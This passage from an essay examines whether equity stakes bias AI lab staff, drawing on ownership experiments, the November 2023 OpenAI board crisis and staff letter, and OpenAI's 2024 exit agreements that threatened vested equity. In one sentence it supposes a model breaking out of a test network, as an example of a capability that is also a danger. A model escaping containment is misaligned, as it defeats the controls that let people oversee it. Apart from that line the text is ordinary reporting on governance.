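After three rises and one fall, this gives 4/6, or 67%, whether or not she owns the good. Participants came close to the correct method for goods they did not own, but with their own goods they became too optimistic after rises and too pessimistic after falls.

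In another experiment, Hartzmark and colleagues gave people portable chargers and showed them real customer ratings. Owners usually want more money for something than other people will pay for it. Good reviews roughly doubled that gap and bad reviews eliminated it, according to Chicago Booth Review's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own*.

Owners exaggerated bad news as well as good, whereas wishful thinking would have made them too optimistic all the time. An engineer with stock might therefore overrate her lab after a successful launch but judge it more harshly than an outsider would after a serious accident. Attention seems to explain this better than self-interest does. When Hartzmark and colleagues asked people only about goods they did not own, the participants overreacted to news about those goods too. A researcher who owns no stock might make the same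 mistake because she thinks about her lab all day.

Hartzmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a long-running survey of American consumers, where people who owned shares extrapolated about twice as much from past market returns as people who did not. They give this result less weight because respondents had chosen whether to invest. Jha and Shayo (2016) faced the same problem in studying whether owning stocks changes political opinions, and also used an experiment, reported in *Financial Market Exposure Raises Support for Peace*.

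Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo gave likely voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, chosen at random, and rewarded them for trading over a period of up to seven weeks. They sent no political messages, but they report in *Valuing Peace* (2019) that the assets shifted votes towards parties more supportive of the peace process. They rule out a direct financial motive for voting a particular way, and a single vote would have had almost no chance of affecting the value of anyone's assets. According to an earlier abstract of *Valuing Peace*, they also set the starting amounts and selling dates at random.

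This is the best evidence that holding assets can change someone's opinion on an issue much larger than the assets. But the participants traded assets as well as owning them, and they had a reason to follow the financial news for weeks. Their opinions may have changed more because of what they learned from the news than because of their financial stake.

A frontier lab could run a similar test without giving anyone new shares. When more employees want to sell in a tender offer than the buyers can accommodate, the lab could choose the sellers by lottery and later ask all the applicants to estimate anonymously how dangerous its models are.

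### What carries over to a frontier lab

The best evidence that ownership influences belief comes from very small stakes. Hartzmark and colleagues' participants owned goods worth $2. The median manager in Oyer and Schaefer's survey received options worth $92,000, about a year's salary, compared with $8 million for the OpenAI engineer in Asplund's estimate. It is unclear how the effects change over such a range, but the distortion can't grow in proportion to the stake. A larger stake also gives an employee more reason to make accurate estimates, at least of the share price, but she could lose much more money by acting on an unwelcome conclusion. Larger stakes therefore seem more likely to keep employees silent than to make their estimates less accurate.

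The experiments with goods and the bets at Google also concerned prices, deadlines and similar business outcomes. An employee deciding whether to help with decisive action would need to judge the danger to other people, and evidence of that danger can also be good news for her shares. For example, a model that breaks out of a test network shows a skill that customers might pay for but also gives people a reason to fear it. These studies do not show whether an employee who owns shares would focus on the skill or the danger.

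Oyer and Schaefer's doubts about whether options motivate employees apply less to a lab than to most companies. They allowed that options could work as an incentive where employees can, with little effort, change the company's value enormously in ways that it can hardly observe. Those conditions are far-fetched for most middle managers, but they fit a researcher who finds a flaw in the safety tests a few days before a decisive action. Saying nothing would take her no effort, might be worth billions of dollars to the company, and might never be discovered.

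Accounting fraud is an imperfect guide to how the researcher would behave. An employee who hides a fraud can usually look up the rule the company is breaking, and since 2010 American law has offered financial rewards for reporting such violations. Nobody has written comparable rules for decisive action. The researcher could persuade herself that the flaw was minor and the plan was right, and keep quiet in good conscience. Call and colleagues' records of grants and lawsuits don't show what the silent employees believed.

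The voters in Jha and Shayo's study held assets that lose value when conflict damages the economy, so it is not surprising that they became more favourable to peace. If holding stock in a single lab shifts opinions in the same way, it should make people more sympathetic to whatever helps that lab, even at its rivals' expense. The effect should be weaker among DeepMind's staff, who hold stock in Alphabet rather than in the lab itself.

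At Google, the traders became less optimistic as they gained experience. They learned every quarter which bets had failed, and those who did badly tended to stop trading. A decisive action would probably happen only once, with no earlier rounds to learn from. The project's own team would also carry it out, and at Google such teams were unusually optimistic about their own work. Longer-serving engineers at Google's headquarters bet less optimistically and helped correct the prices. A lab that kept its plan secret from everyone outside the team would lose that correction.

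## November 2023: the OpenAI share sale, the dismissal and the staff letter

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He had his job back by late the following Tuesday, after 747 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many of them had been waiting to sell some of their profit units to outside investors, and his dismissal put that sale in doubt. The staff overruled the board, which had legal control of the company, and nearly all of them had a financial stake in the result.

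### The sale that was under way

The venture firm Thrive Capital was leading a tender offer for staff units that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. That was about three times its $28 billion valuation in an April funding round, according to HRKatha. The buyers would take up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more, from employees and other investors, The Information reported. They expected to complete the purchase in December.

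For most staff, the rise in price mattered more than the sale. Wccftech puts a typical equity package at OpenAI at $2 million over four years, plus a base salary of about $300,000. A package of that size granted at April's valuation would have been worth about $6.1 million at the new price, although most of it would not have vested. The sale could turn only a small part of this wealth into cash. Split evenly among 770 employees, $1 billion comes to $1.3 million each, or less if outside investors also sold.

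### From Friday to Tuesday

On the Friday, Altman joined a video call from Las Vegas with four of the directors. One of them, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, told him he was out, according to *Artificial* (2024), The Wall Street Journal's podcast series about the company. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no examples. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news minutes before everyone else. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers then resigned too. At a company-wide meeting, employees asked whether they would ever learn what Altman had done, and Sutskever told them they would not.

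By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell had told The Information that they no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price if it did. By that night the sale looked safe again, because staff were working to bring Altman and Brockman back. The price of everyone's units now depended largely on whether that effort succeeded.

The directors were meanwhile discussing a merger with Anthropic, which could have affected those units even more. In an October 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that Anthropic's leaders had joined a call with the board that weekend about the proposal, which would have put Anthropic in charge. He was "very unhappy" about it and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. Joining a rival is one of the things OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause might have required, but the talks ended almost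 at once because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, so they don't show how the staff would have reacted.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return. The board instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive. Shear replaced Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, who had held the post since Friday. Staff responded to the announcement with middle-finger emojis on the company's messaging system. Microsoft then said it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, and that other OpenAI employees could join them.

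The letter was circulating by Monday morning. Shontell (2023), in *The OpenAI saga is far from over*, reported more than 500 signatures before noon. By the end of the day there were 747, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Shontell also wrote that the buyers had not yet wired the money for the staff's units, and that the deal was "as good as dead" without Altman. Beltran (2023), in *OpenAI's investors are trying to bring Sam Altman back*, reported that some of OpenAI's venture investors feared their holdings would become worthless and considered suing the board. The directors still refused to give in that evening, and were prepared to find out whether the staff would really quit.

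The directors gave way late on Tuesday, and Altman returned as chief executive. Sutskever and two of the outside directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and the economist Lawrence Summers replaced them, according to Fortune (2023). The share sale went ahead at the original valuation of $86 billion, and employees had an extra month, until 5 January 2024, to decide whether to sell.

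### The demands and the stated reasons

Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reprinted the letter in full. The staff wanted every director to resign, and the board to appoint two new lead independent directors, "such as" Taylor and the former congressman Will Hurd, and bring back Altman and Brockman. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join the new group at Microsoft, and would do so "imminently". The phrase "may choose to resign" didn't commit anyone to resigning, which made the letter easier to sign.

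Most of their reasons concerned the board's conduct. The staff wrote that the dismissal had jeopardised their work and undermined OpenAI's mission. They complained that the directors had never given written evidence for their allegations despite many requests, had negotiated in bad faith, and had replaced Murati against the company's interests. They concluded that the board was not competent to oversee OpenAI.

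The staff who signed the letter did not mention their units or the share sale. We can infer little from that, since people appealing to a nonprofit board that is supposed to serve humanity would have been foolish to bring up their own money. More surprisingly, they barely praised Altman and did not deny that he had misled the board.

Their last complaint was that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". According to Sutskever's deposition, the executives had argued that OpenAI would collapse if Altman stayed away and that this would go against its mission, and Toner had answered that a collapse would not go against the mission. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but he was sure that this was not such a case.

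OpenAI had told its employees much the same thing as Toner when it had them agree that the Charter came first. They still had good reason to object in November 2023, because nobody had told them what losing their company would achieve.

The staff did not get everything they asked for. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal, kept his seat. Altman and Brockman returned to their jobs but not to the board, and OpenAI agreed to an independent review of what had happened.

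### What Microsoft offered for the lost units

An employee deciding whether to leave for Microsoft would have needed to know what would happen to her OpenAI units. The signatories wrote only that Microsoft had assured them of positions for everyone. On Tuesday, after nearly all OpenAI staff had signed, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, publicly promised them a role that "matches your compensation", according to CRN's *Microsoft Prepared To Poach Hundreds Of OpenAI Employees, CTO Says*. He did not mention lost equity. A day earlier, Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, had offered to match the "full cash & equity" of any OpenAI researcher who resigned, Fortune (2023) reported, but this too could have meant only future pay.

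The difference is large for the engineer in Asplund's estimate, who held $8 million of units. Microsoft could have matched her compensation by paying her $925,000 a year in salary and Microsoft stock from then on, but she would still have held $8 million of claims on the future profits of a company that had just lost its staff. To make up for their lost value, Microsoft would have had to buy the units or give her something of equal value.

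Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, privately wrote to Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that paying employees for their equity would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's vested units. The messages came out in Musk's lawsuit, and Siegler, in *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*, takes them as proof that Microsoft would have paid. But the figures are Lightcap's estimate, and Siegler quotes no reply in which Nadella agreed to them.

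Siegler also treats the $25 billion as roughly the price of the whole company, because he uses an older valuation of $29 billion. At the price of the pending sale, $25 billion would have been about 29% of OpenAI, which seems more plausible given that Microsoft had a claim to 49% of the profits. The $1 billion sale would have turned at most a twenty-fifth of the staff's holdings into cash, so even if the investors had paid before the dismissal, the staff would still have had about $24 billion at stake.

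Anonymous employees later described Microsoft's offer to match their pay as a verbal promise with no legal force, according to a second-hand summary by Wccftech. Employees who signed on the Monday could therefore hope that Microsoft would cover their losses, but they had no public commitment to rely on. Altman's return to OpenAI was the surest way to protect their units. This made the letter an odd threat, because many signatories would have lost a great deal by carrying it out.

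### Six possible reasons for signing

Money is only one of the reasons people have suggested for why nearly all the staff signed the letter. Each reason implies something different about who would have been likely to sign and what might have changed their minds.

| Reason for signing | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Money | People with more to lose sign sooner and in greater numbers, and would care less if their units were safe |
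| Loyalty to Altman | People who distrusted him hold back |
| A dismissal without reasons | Signers complain about the lack of evidence, and good evidence would have changed some minds |
| Fear of collapse | Even Altman's critics sign once the company seems likely to fall apart |
| Pressure from colleagues | Late signers have more private doubts than early ones |
| Work visas | Foreign staff sign more readily than citizens with similar holdings |

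These reasons can reinforce each other. An engineer might fear the company's collapse because she would lose her units, her visa and her favourite colleagues at once.

### The case for money

The Wall Street Journal's reporters named the frozen share sale as one reason staff supported Altman, since employees "were all about to become very rich". Anonymous accounts in Wccftech also list the equity and the tender offer among the things staff did not want to give up, and describe the threat to join Microsoft as a bluff to get Altman reinstated. But these accounts explain why employees did not want to work for Microsoft, which is not quite the same as why they signed the letter. The three worried sellers who spoke to The Information had already left OpenAI and could not sign, so their accounts don't show why staff signed either.

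The number of signatures cannot show whether staff with more at stake were keener to sign, because almost all staff had something to lose and almost all of them signed. Those hired in the spring of 2023 had nothing to sell in the tender offer because of the one-year vesting cliff. At most 23 people did not sign the letter, so most of these newcomers must have signed, unless there were very few of them. They cannot have signed for cash from the sale, but they did have unvested units that would have lost value if OpenAI collapsed.

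One signature was also unlikely to decide whether Altman returned. Suppose that Asplund's engineer would lose 90% of her $8 million if he stayed away, and that her signature raised the chance of his return by a tenth of a percentage point. Signing would then be worth $7,200 to her on average, which is small compared with the $7.2 million that depended on what everyone else did. If she thought that signing was wrong, or that it might damage her career, $7,200 would probably not have persuaded her to sign. The financial motive was stronger for senior people whose signatures could lead dozens of others to sign.

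Sutskever was one of those people, and the only signer whose views on his own equity are on record under oath. By Lightcap's figures, his vested units were worth about $4 billion. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had been concerned about losing his equity that weekend, he answered, "I was not concerned." His own lawyer told him not to say what the equity was worth. At the trial in May 2026, he put his stake at about $7 billion, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

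His conduct partly supports his answer. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that he had once turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, and he voted to dismiss Altman while holding those billions in units. But he also testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, so he may not have realised that his vote put his fortune at risk. He also made the denial nearly two years later, when he still owned a large part of a company that was being sued.

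On Monday night the three independent directors, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who held no equity in OpenAI, were still refusing to resign, while Sutskever, who held $4 billion of it, had already changed sides. This is what we would expect if money decided the matter, but Sutskever was also the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI every day, and friends there had spent the weekend begging him to reconsider. His stake and his friendships both set him apart from the other directors, so we cannot tell from this one case which of them mattered.

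### Loyalty and the people who had complained

Many employees clearly admired Altman. Scores of them publicly posted heart emojis after his dismissal, and the Journal's reporters described him as an inspiring leader whose staff enjoyed working on what they saw as one of the most important products in the history of technology. The three researchers who resigned on the Friday are stronger evidence, because they took a real financial risk by leaving before Microsoft had offered anybody a job and while the share sale was still pending. The risk was perhaps smaller than it looks, since investors were already promising to support Altman and might have funded a new company.

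Some of the people who signed the letter had wanted Altman gone, so loyalty does not explain their signatures. Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time", according to Reuters. Murati had supplied most of the screenshots for a 52-page memo in which Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". She was still the first to sign the letter, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志 about Karen Hao's book on OpenAI.

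Murati later stood by her complaints. In testimony for the trial, she said Altman once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review. Asked whether he had told the truth, she said no, as Harrison Dupré reported in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). Toner has said that two executives went to the board in October 2023 with documents and screenshots and called the atmosphere around Altman toxic. OpenAI's spokesperson nevertheless told the Journal that the senior leadership had unanimously asked for his return.

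OpenAI has cited the letter as evidence that staff supported Altman. When Toner gave a fuller account of the dismissal in 2024, Taylor, by then the board's chair, responded that more than 95% of employees had asked for Altman's reinstatement. The figure is accurate, but it includes two people who had spent months helping to build the case against him.

### A dismissal without reasons

The staff's complaint that the board had never explained itself is the motive with the most direct evidence, because they wrote it down at the time and later testimony supports it. The directors had Sutskever's memo and did not show it to the staff. Sutskever said in his deposition that he sent it to the three independent directors in a form that would disappear because he feared it would leak, and that he kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

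Toner gave a similar explanation on a podcast in 2024. She said the directors believed that Altman would fight them as soon as he suspected anything, so they told almost nobody except their lawyers. This does not explain why they stayed silent once the dismissal was public, though it may have been a sensible way to prepare it. In December 2023, after Altman had been reinstated as the staff demanded, Toner told the Journal that the aim of the dismissal had been to "strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) reported. She also said that OpenAI had used an "intimidation tactic" to get her to restore Altman.

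At the trial she described "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, with no single cause (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Altman denied being dishonest. The board did not publish any of the incidents, though a pattern of many small ones is hard to explain in a short statement. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

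It is less clear that evidence would have changed the outcome. Murati and Sutskever knew more of the evidence than almost anyone, and both signed the letter, so for them at least, something outweighed what they knew. Ordinary engineers knew less, and had to choose between a board that would not explain itself and executives they worked with every day. Many reasonable people with no shares would have sided with the executives.

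Equity could still have influenced whom OpenAI's staff believed, since the value of their units had just tripled under Altman. But nobody measured whether their trust in management changed with the price of their units, as Cowgill and Zitzewitz had done at Google.

### Fear that the company would fall apart

Sutskever told the court that he had signed the letter to try to keep the company from being destroyed, Ortutay and O'Brien reported. On the Monday of the letter, he posted that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do all he could to reunite the company. Fear of collapse explains better than loyalty why he would vote against Altman on Friday and ask for him back on Monday, since he could have come to expect more harm from the dismissal without changing his opinion of Altman.

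The fear seems to have come from inside the company. According to Reuters, he testified that he stayed off the internet for most of the weekend and did not know at first about Microsoft's plan to hire everyone. But he heard the executives tell the board that OpenAI would not survive without Altman. Toner later said staff had faced the same stark choice between Altman's return with a new board and the end of the company.

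As more staff signed the letter, its warning became more likely to come true. If only ten people had signed, the board could have replaced everyone who left. Once 500 had signed, a hesitant employee had to consider what her job would be like if most of her colleagues left, which gave her a reason to sign even if she thought the signers were wrong. Her signature then increased the pressure on the next person. A group can become unanimous this way even if many members would have preferred to give the new chief executive a chance.

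Fear of collapse is difficult to separate from money, because a collapse would have both ended the research and made the units worthless. Someone without equity would still have worried about her job, her colleagues and years of work. But she would have had less reason to reject a slower decline, such as an OpenAI that survived under Shear, lost a third of its staff and was worth $30 billion instead of $86 billion. The research could have continued, but Asplund's engineer would have lost about $5 million. The board never managed to make such an offer, so nobody knows how staff would have responded.

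### Pressure from colleagues

More than 500 employees had signed by late Monday morning, and roughly 250 of the eventual 747 signers added their names after that. If people signed against their better judgment, most of them were probably in this last third. These later signers could see that Altman might return, and that he and their managers could then tell who had not supported him.

Sutskever faced the most pressure. Employees sent him many messages asking him to stop, and late on Sunday Brockman's wife, Anna, cried as she pleaded with him in the office lobby, the Journal reported. He had officiated at the couple's wedding. Toner has said outsiders do not appreciate how afraid people were of crossing Altman, who in her view had a history of retaliating against critics. She was describing other people's fears, and she had lost her board seat in the dispute, so her account needs support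 from a staff member.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, did not sign the letter and has said that there was pressure to do so. He held equity, so at least one person with a stake could refuse. Refusing to sign also did not necessarily mean siding with the board. Aschenbrenner agreed that the directors should resign but objected to details of the letter, including what he regarded as too little assurance that the new board would be independent.

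A small early count suggests that employees' convictions affected whether they signed. When about 700 people had signed, they included only five of the nine OpenAI employees who had co-written a paper on interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). If each of the nine had been as likely to sign as the average employee, the chance of five or fewer signatures would have been less than 1%. The count may be misleading if someone chose this team because its names were missing, and some of the other four may have signed later that day. But these researchers were paid in the same kind of units as everyone else, so equity is unlikely to explain their reluctance. They may have trusted the board more, worried more about safety, or had colleagues who were also holding back.

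### Work visas

Foreign employees had a reason to want a quick settlement that had nothing to do with Altman. Someone in the United States on an H-1B visa, a common permit for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. If OpenAI had collapsed, an employee on this visa might have had to move a family abroad within two months. Microsoft's promise of a job for everyone would have made signing the letter feel safer, if Microsoft also took over the visa.

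Concern about visas is a plausible motive for signing, but there is almost no evidence for it. The signatories did not mention visas, and OpenAI has not said how many of its staff held one. Visas also cannot account for much of the total, because 97% of employees signed, so most citizens must have signed too. Visas might have mattered more if the dispute had lasted, because employees on visas who resign have to find a new employer quickly, while citizens with savings can wait.

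### The missing comparison

OpenAI's employees, nearly all of whom had a financial interest in the outcome, overturned a decision that the board had full legal authority to make. They had help from Microsoft, whose job offer made their threat to leave believable, and from investors, who were threatening to sue. Shontell wrote that, as she understood it, one of the venture firms had helped draft the letter. If so, two groups with claims on the same future profits were working together, though the employees may have had their own reasons for agreeing with it.

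Nobody can tell from the 747 signatures how many people would have signed if OpenAI had paid them entirely in cash. Even a good estimate would not settle whether equity changed the result, because that also depends on who would have signed. Suppose only 300 would have signed without any units. If they included most of the people who knew how to train OpenAI's models, the board would have faced the same threat and probably backed down anyway. Equity determined who ran the company if those key people were instead among the other 447.

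OpenAI is best placed to investigate this, because it has the records of every grant and could ask people when they signed. It could then check whether, among colleagues hired a few months apart, those with larger gains signed sooner. Outsiders would find this harder to study, because at most 23 employees did not sign, few of them have spoken publicly, and some may have been on holiday rather than refusing.

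## 2024: exit agreements and the threat to earned equity

After leaving the company, few OpenAI employees explained the choices they had made in November 2023. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported one likely reason. OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and had told them they could lose their vested units if they refused. The exit agreements are better evidence than the staff letter of how equity affects conduct, because each person decided alone and knew roughly how much money depended on the decision.

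### What departing employees had to sign

Ruth, the engineer with the four-year grant, would have kept her vested shares when she resigned, but an OpenAI employee could not count on keeping hers. OpenAI told departing employees by letter that anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them, according to documents Piper obtained for Vox. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over anything that happened in the job. Companies often offer severance pay in exchange for a release, but OpenAI offered only the equity the employee had already earned.

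The agreement also contained a non-disparagement clause that barred her from criticising OpenAI for the rest of her life. Piper (2024) reported in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. If she refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, she could lose every vested unit. According to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, the ban covered anything that might damage OpenAI's finances or reputation, so even an accurate account of a failed safety test might have breached it.

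Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision on equity dated from 2019, the year the company created its equity units. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* pointed out that many current employees did not know what terms they would face on leaving, because former employees could not talk about them. The staff who threatened to leave for Microsoft in November 2023 would have received the same kind of exit papers if they had left.

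OpenAI also gave people little time to decide. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week to study them and was told that the company required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

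The founding documents of the holding company that managed staff units also let OpenAI reduce the vested units of anyone it dismissed to zero and decide who took part in tender offers. It could also buy out anyone who left, at any time, for the "fair market value" of the units, according to CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company’s control over their millions of dollars in* (2024). This worried former employees because, with each grant, they had sent the tax authorities a form that put the units' fair market value at $0. A value on the day of a grant would not normally determine the price years later, and OpenAI said it had never forced anyone to sell for nothing. But one former employee asked in late May whether the company would ever force a sale, and in what circumstances, and he had not received an answer when CNBC published its report in June.

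### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on governance and forecasts of AI progress at OpenAI for two years. He resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, and he did not sign the exit papers. A few weeks later, LessWrong forum user simeon_c suggested that donors might repay some of what this had cost him. Kokotajlo replied that the equity he gave up had probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He confirmed to another reader that this meant losing $85 for every $15 the family had left.

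News outlets put the units' value at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI. At the lower figure, the family would have kept about $300,000.

He wrote that he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in the future but was not yet sure what he would say, and that media attention scared him a little. He was still bound by the confidentiality obligations he had accepted when he joined, so refusing to sign left him free to express opinions but not to publish the company's secrets. He did not know whether the sacrifice had been worth it, and another user asked whether his freedom to speak would do more good than donating the money.

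Kokotajlo's refusal shows that some people will give up most of what they own rather than promise silence. It is stronger evidence than a resignation that forfeits unvested equity. Jacob Coxon, for example, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, but he could not have left then without giving them up. Kokotajlo had already left and could have kept his units by signing a document that hundreds of others had signed.

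We know less about the people who signed. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have done so, and Piper wrote that most former employees gave in under pressure. But signing was a small sacrifice for someone who had no criticism to make or would never have made it in public. Suppose 50 of the 500 had serious worries about safety. Then the threat silenced at most 50 people, and the other 450 signatures are not evidence of whether money affects conduct. Nobody has asked the signers whether they had such worries.

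Jan Leike, who with Ilya Sutskever had led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, also criticised the company, writing on 17 May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had not yet publicly dropped its threat to earned equity. But Leike had resigned only days earlier, so he still had most of his 60 days to sign the exit agreement and may not have decided whether to.

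### What Altman said he knew

OpenAI responded to Piper's first report by saying that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Her sources told her that this promise was a change of policy. When she asked a spokesperson whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

Sam Altman posted an apology the next day, 18 May. He wrote that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" and that the exit documents should never have contained a provision on cancelling it. He said he had not known about the provision and should have. Kwon told staff that the team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, and took the blame for not noticing it sooner.

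Four days later, Piper published documents that make this hard to accept in full. Kwon and Diane Yoon, then OpenAI's vice-president of people, had signed a separation letter containing the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the secret non-disparagement agreement. Altman's signature appears three times on the holding company's founding documents, dated 10 April 2023, which include the 60-day condition and the power to wipe out the units of dismissed staff.

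Altman may have signed without reading every clause, since chief executives sign many documents that lawyers give them. His 2022 text to Elon Musk about the board's power to cancel equity shows that he had thought about cancelling equity six months before he signed, but it doesn't prove that he knew of a plan to use that power against critics. OpenAI did not directly answer when Piper asked how the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge.

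Whether Altman knew about the threat made little difference to a former employee. The people handling her departure were using it, and she could not have known that the chief executive would disown it.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the first report. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at a staff meeting on 22 May, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). On 23 May the company wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released most of them from their promise not to criticise it, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported. The exception was for mutual clauses, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Kokotajlo, who had believed he was giving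 up his units when he refused to sign, therefore kept his right to them.

In August, Altman said the abandoned provisions had given OpenAI "the right (although it was never used)" to cancel vested equity, according to The Washington Post (2024).

### Why an unused threat can work

OpenAI's main defence was that it had never taken anyone's units. But a threat can affect people even if nobody carries it out, because what matters to them is what might happen:

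Expected loss from speaking = chance that the company cancels the units × value of the units

A former employee in roughly Kokotajlo's position might have $1.7 million in vested units and $300,000 in other savings. Losing the units would leave her with only 15% of her wealth, so the risk matters more to her than the average loss suggests. Economists often assume that losing half of one's wealth hurts about as much at any level of wealth. If that is true of her, and the chance of cancellation is *p*, she would pay at most $2 million × (1 − 0.15^*p*) to eliminate the risk.

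| Chance that OpenAI cancels her units | Average loss from speaking | The most she would pay to remove the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $17,000 | $38,000 |
| 5% | $85,000 | $181,000 |
| 10% | $170,000 | $346,000 |
| 25% | $425,000 | $755,000 |
| 50% | $850,000 | $1.2 million |

Criticising a former employer rarely earns the critic any money. If her warning makes AI safer, everyone shares the benefit, as with helping a rival under the stop-and-assist clause, but she alone bears the risk. If there were a 5% chance of her equity being cancelled, she would have to think that publishing her criticism was worth $181,000 of her own money, and many decent people would leave it to someone else.

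The cost depends heavily on what else she owns. With $20 million in other assets, she would pay about $18,000 to remove a 1% risk to the same units, less than half as much. The threat therefore mattered most to people with nearly all their wealth in OpenAI, as many staff had before larger share sales let them cash out more of it.

OpenAI had never cancelled any units, but that doesn't mean the chance of cancellation was close to zero. A company has to punish critics only if there are some. If everyone signs and keeps quiet, it will never cancel a unit, and its record will look the same as that of a company whose threats nobody believes.

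Secrecy made this worse, because former employees could not learn from one another. Under the estimation rule from Hartzmark and colleagues' experiment, the estimated chance of cancellation is one half when there are no known critics. After ten people have criticised the company and kept their units, it drops to 1/12, or about 8%, and the average loss falls from $850,000 to about $142,000. Nobody would start at 50%, since cancelling a well-known researcher's equity would have brought OpenAI a lawsuit and terrible publicity. Still, seeing ten people criticise the company openly and keep their units would have reassured an eleventh, and the secrecy clause helped prevent that.

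She might have won in court. Courts generally enforce a promise only if the person who made it got something in return, and letting her keep units she already owned probably doesn't count. Suppose she thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI would cancel her units and a 75% chance that a judge would then restore them. That leaves a 5% chance of losing them for good, an expected loss of $85,000, not counting legal fees or two years of litigation.

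### Units that nobody may buy

One former employee refused the first set of papers and consulted a lawyer. Instead of telling him that it could cancel his units, OpenAI then wrote that if he did not sign, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or other chances to sell. Piper pointed out that the company could do this and still truthfully state that it had never clawed anything back.

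Staff could sell their equity only when OpenAI arranged a sale, so a holder excluded from those sales would have kept her $1.7 million on paper but could not have spent it on a house, medical treatment or living expenses while she looked for work. She also could not have protected herself against a fall in the price. If the units had lost half their value while her colleagues were selling, she would have lost $850,000 even though none of her units had been cancelled.

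Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months, was in a similar position, though for an ordinary reason and not as a punishment. He told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, that he held about $700,000 in shares that he could not sell until the company had listed and the lock-up had ended. The shares were a huge part of his net worth, he thought they could easily fall by half, and he found himself worrying about them. A company that could put chosen critics in this position would have a strong hold over them.

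OpenAI's valuation rose roughly tenfold between early 2024 and 2026, so an equity holder who was unable to sell may have ended up with several times as much as colleagues who sold early. She could not have known that in 2024, and she would still have gone without the money in the meantime.

OpenAI already treated former employees less well than current staff. CNBC reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell at most $2 million each, compared with $10 million for current employees, and usually sold months later. At that limit, the engineer with $8 million of units could have sold only a quarter of them in one offer after leaving. People who had joined competitors had to sell in separate private transactions. OpenAI explained that sellers in the same offer must legally receive the same information, and that it did not want to show its finances to people at rival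 labs.

That concern is reasonable. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally leave themselves a lot of discretion over such transactions. This makes exclusion a more durable threat than cancellation, because a lab can cite business reasons and common practice for leaving a critic out of a sale, while cancelling her vested equity is almost unheard of.

In June 2024 OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would be able to take part equally in its annual tender offers, and it withdrew the forced-sale provision, according to CNBC (2024). In July five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) asked OpenAI to give up any power to keep critics out of tender offers. The company replied that it had never cancelled vested equity, but did not answer the question about sales. Goldman (2024) reported in *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about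 to get a huge payday* that current staff still had priority in that December's sale if there were too many sellers.

### "A Right to Warn"

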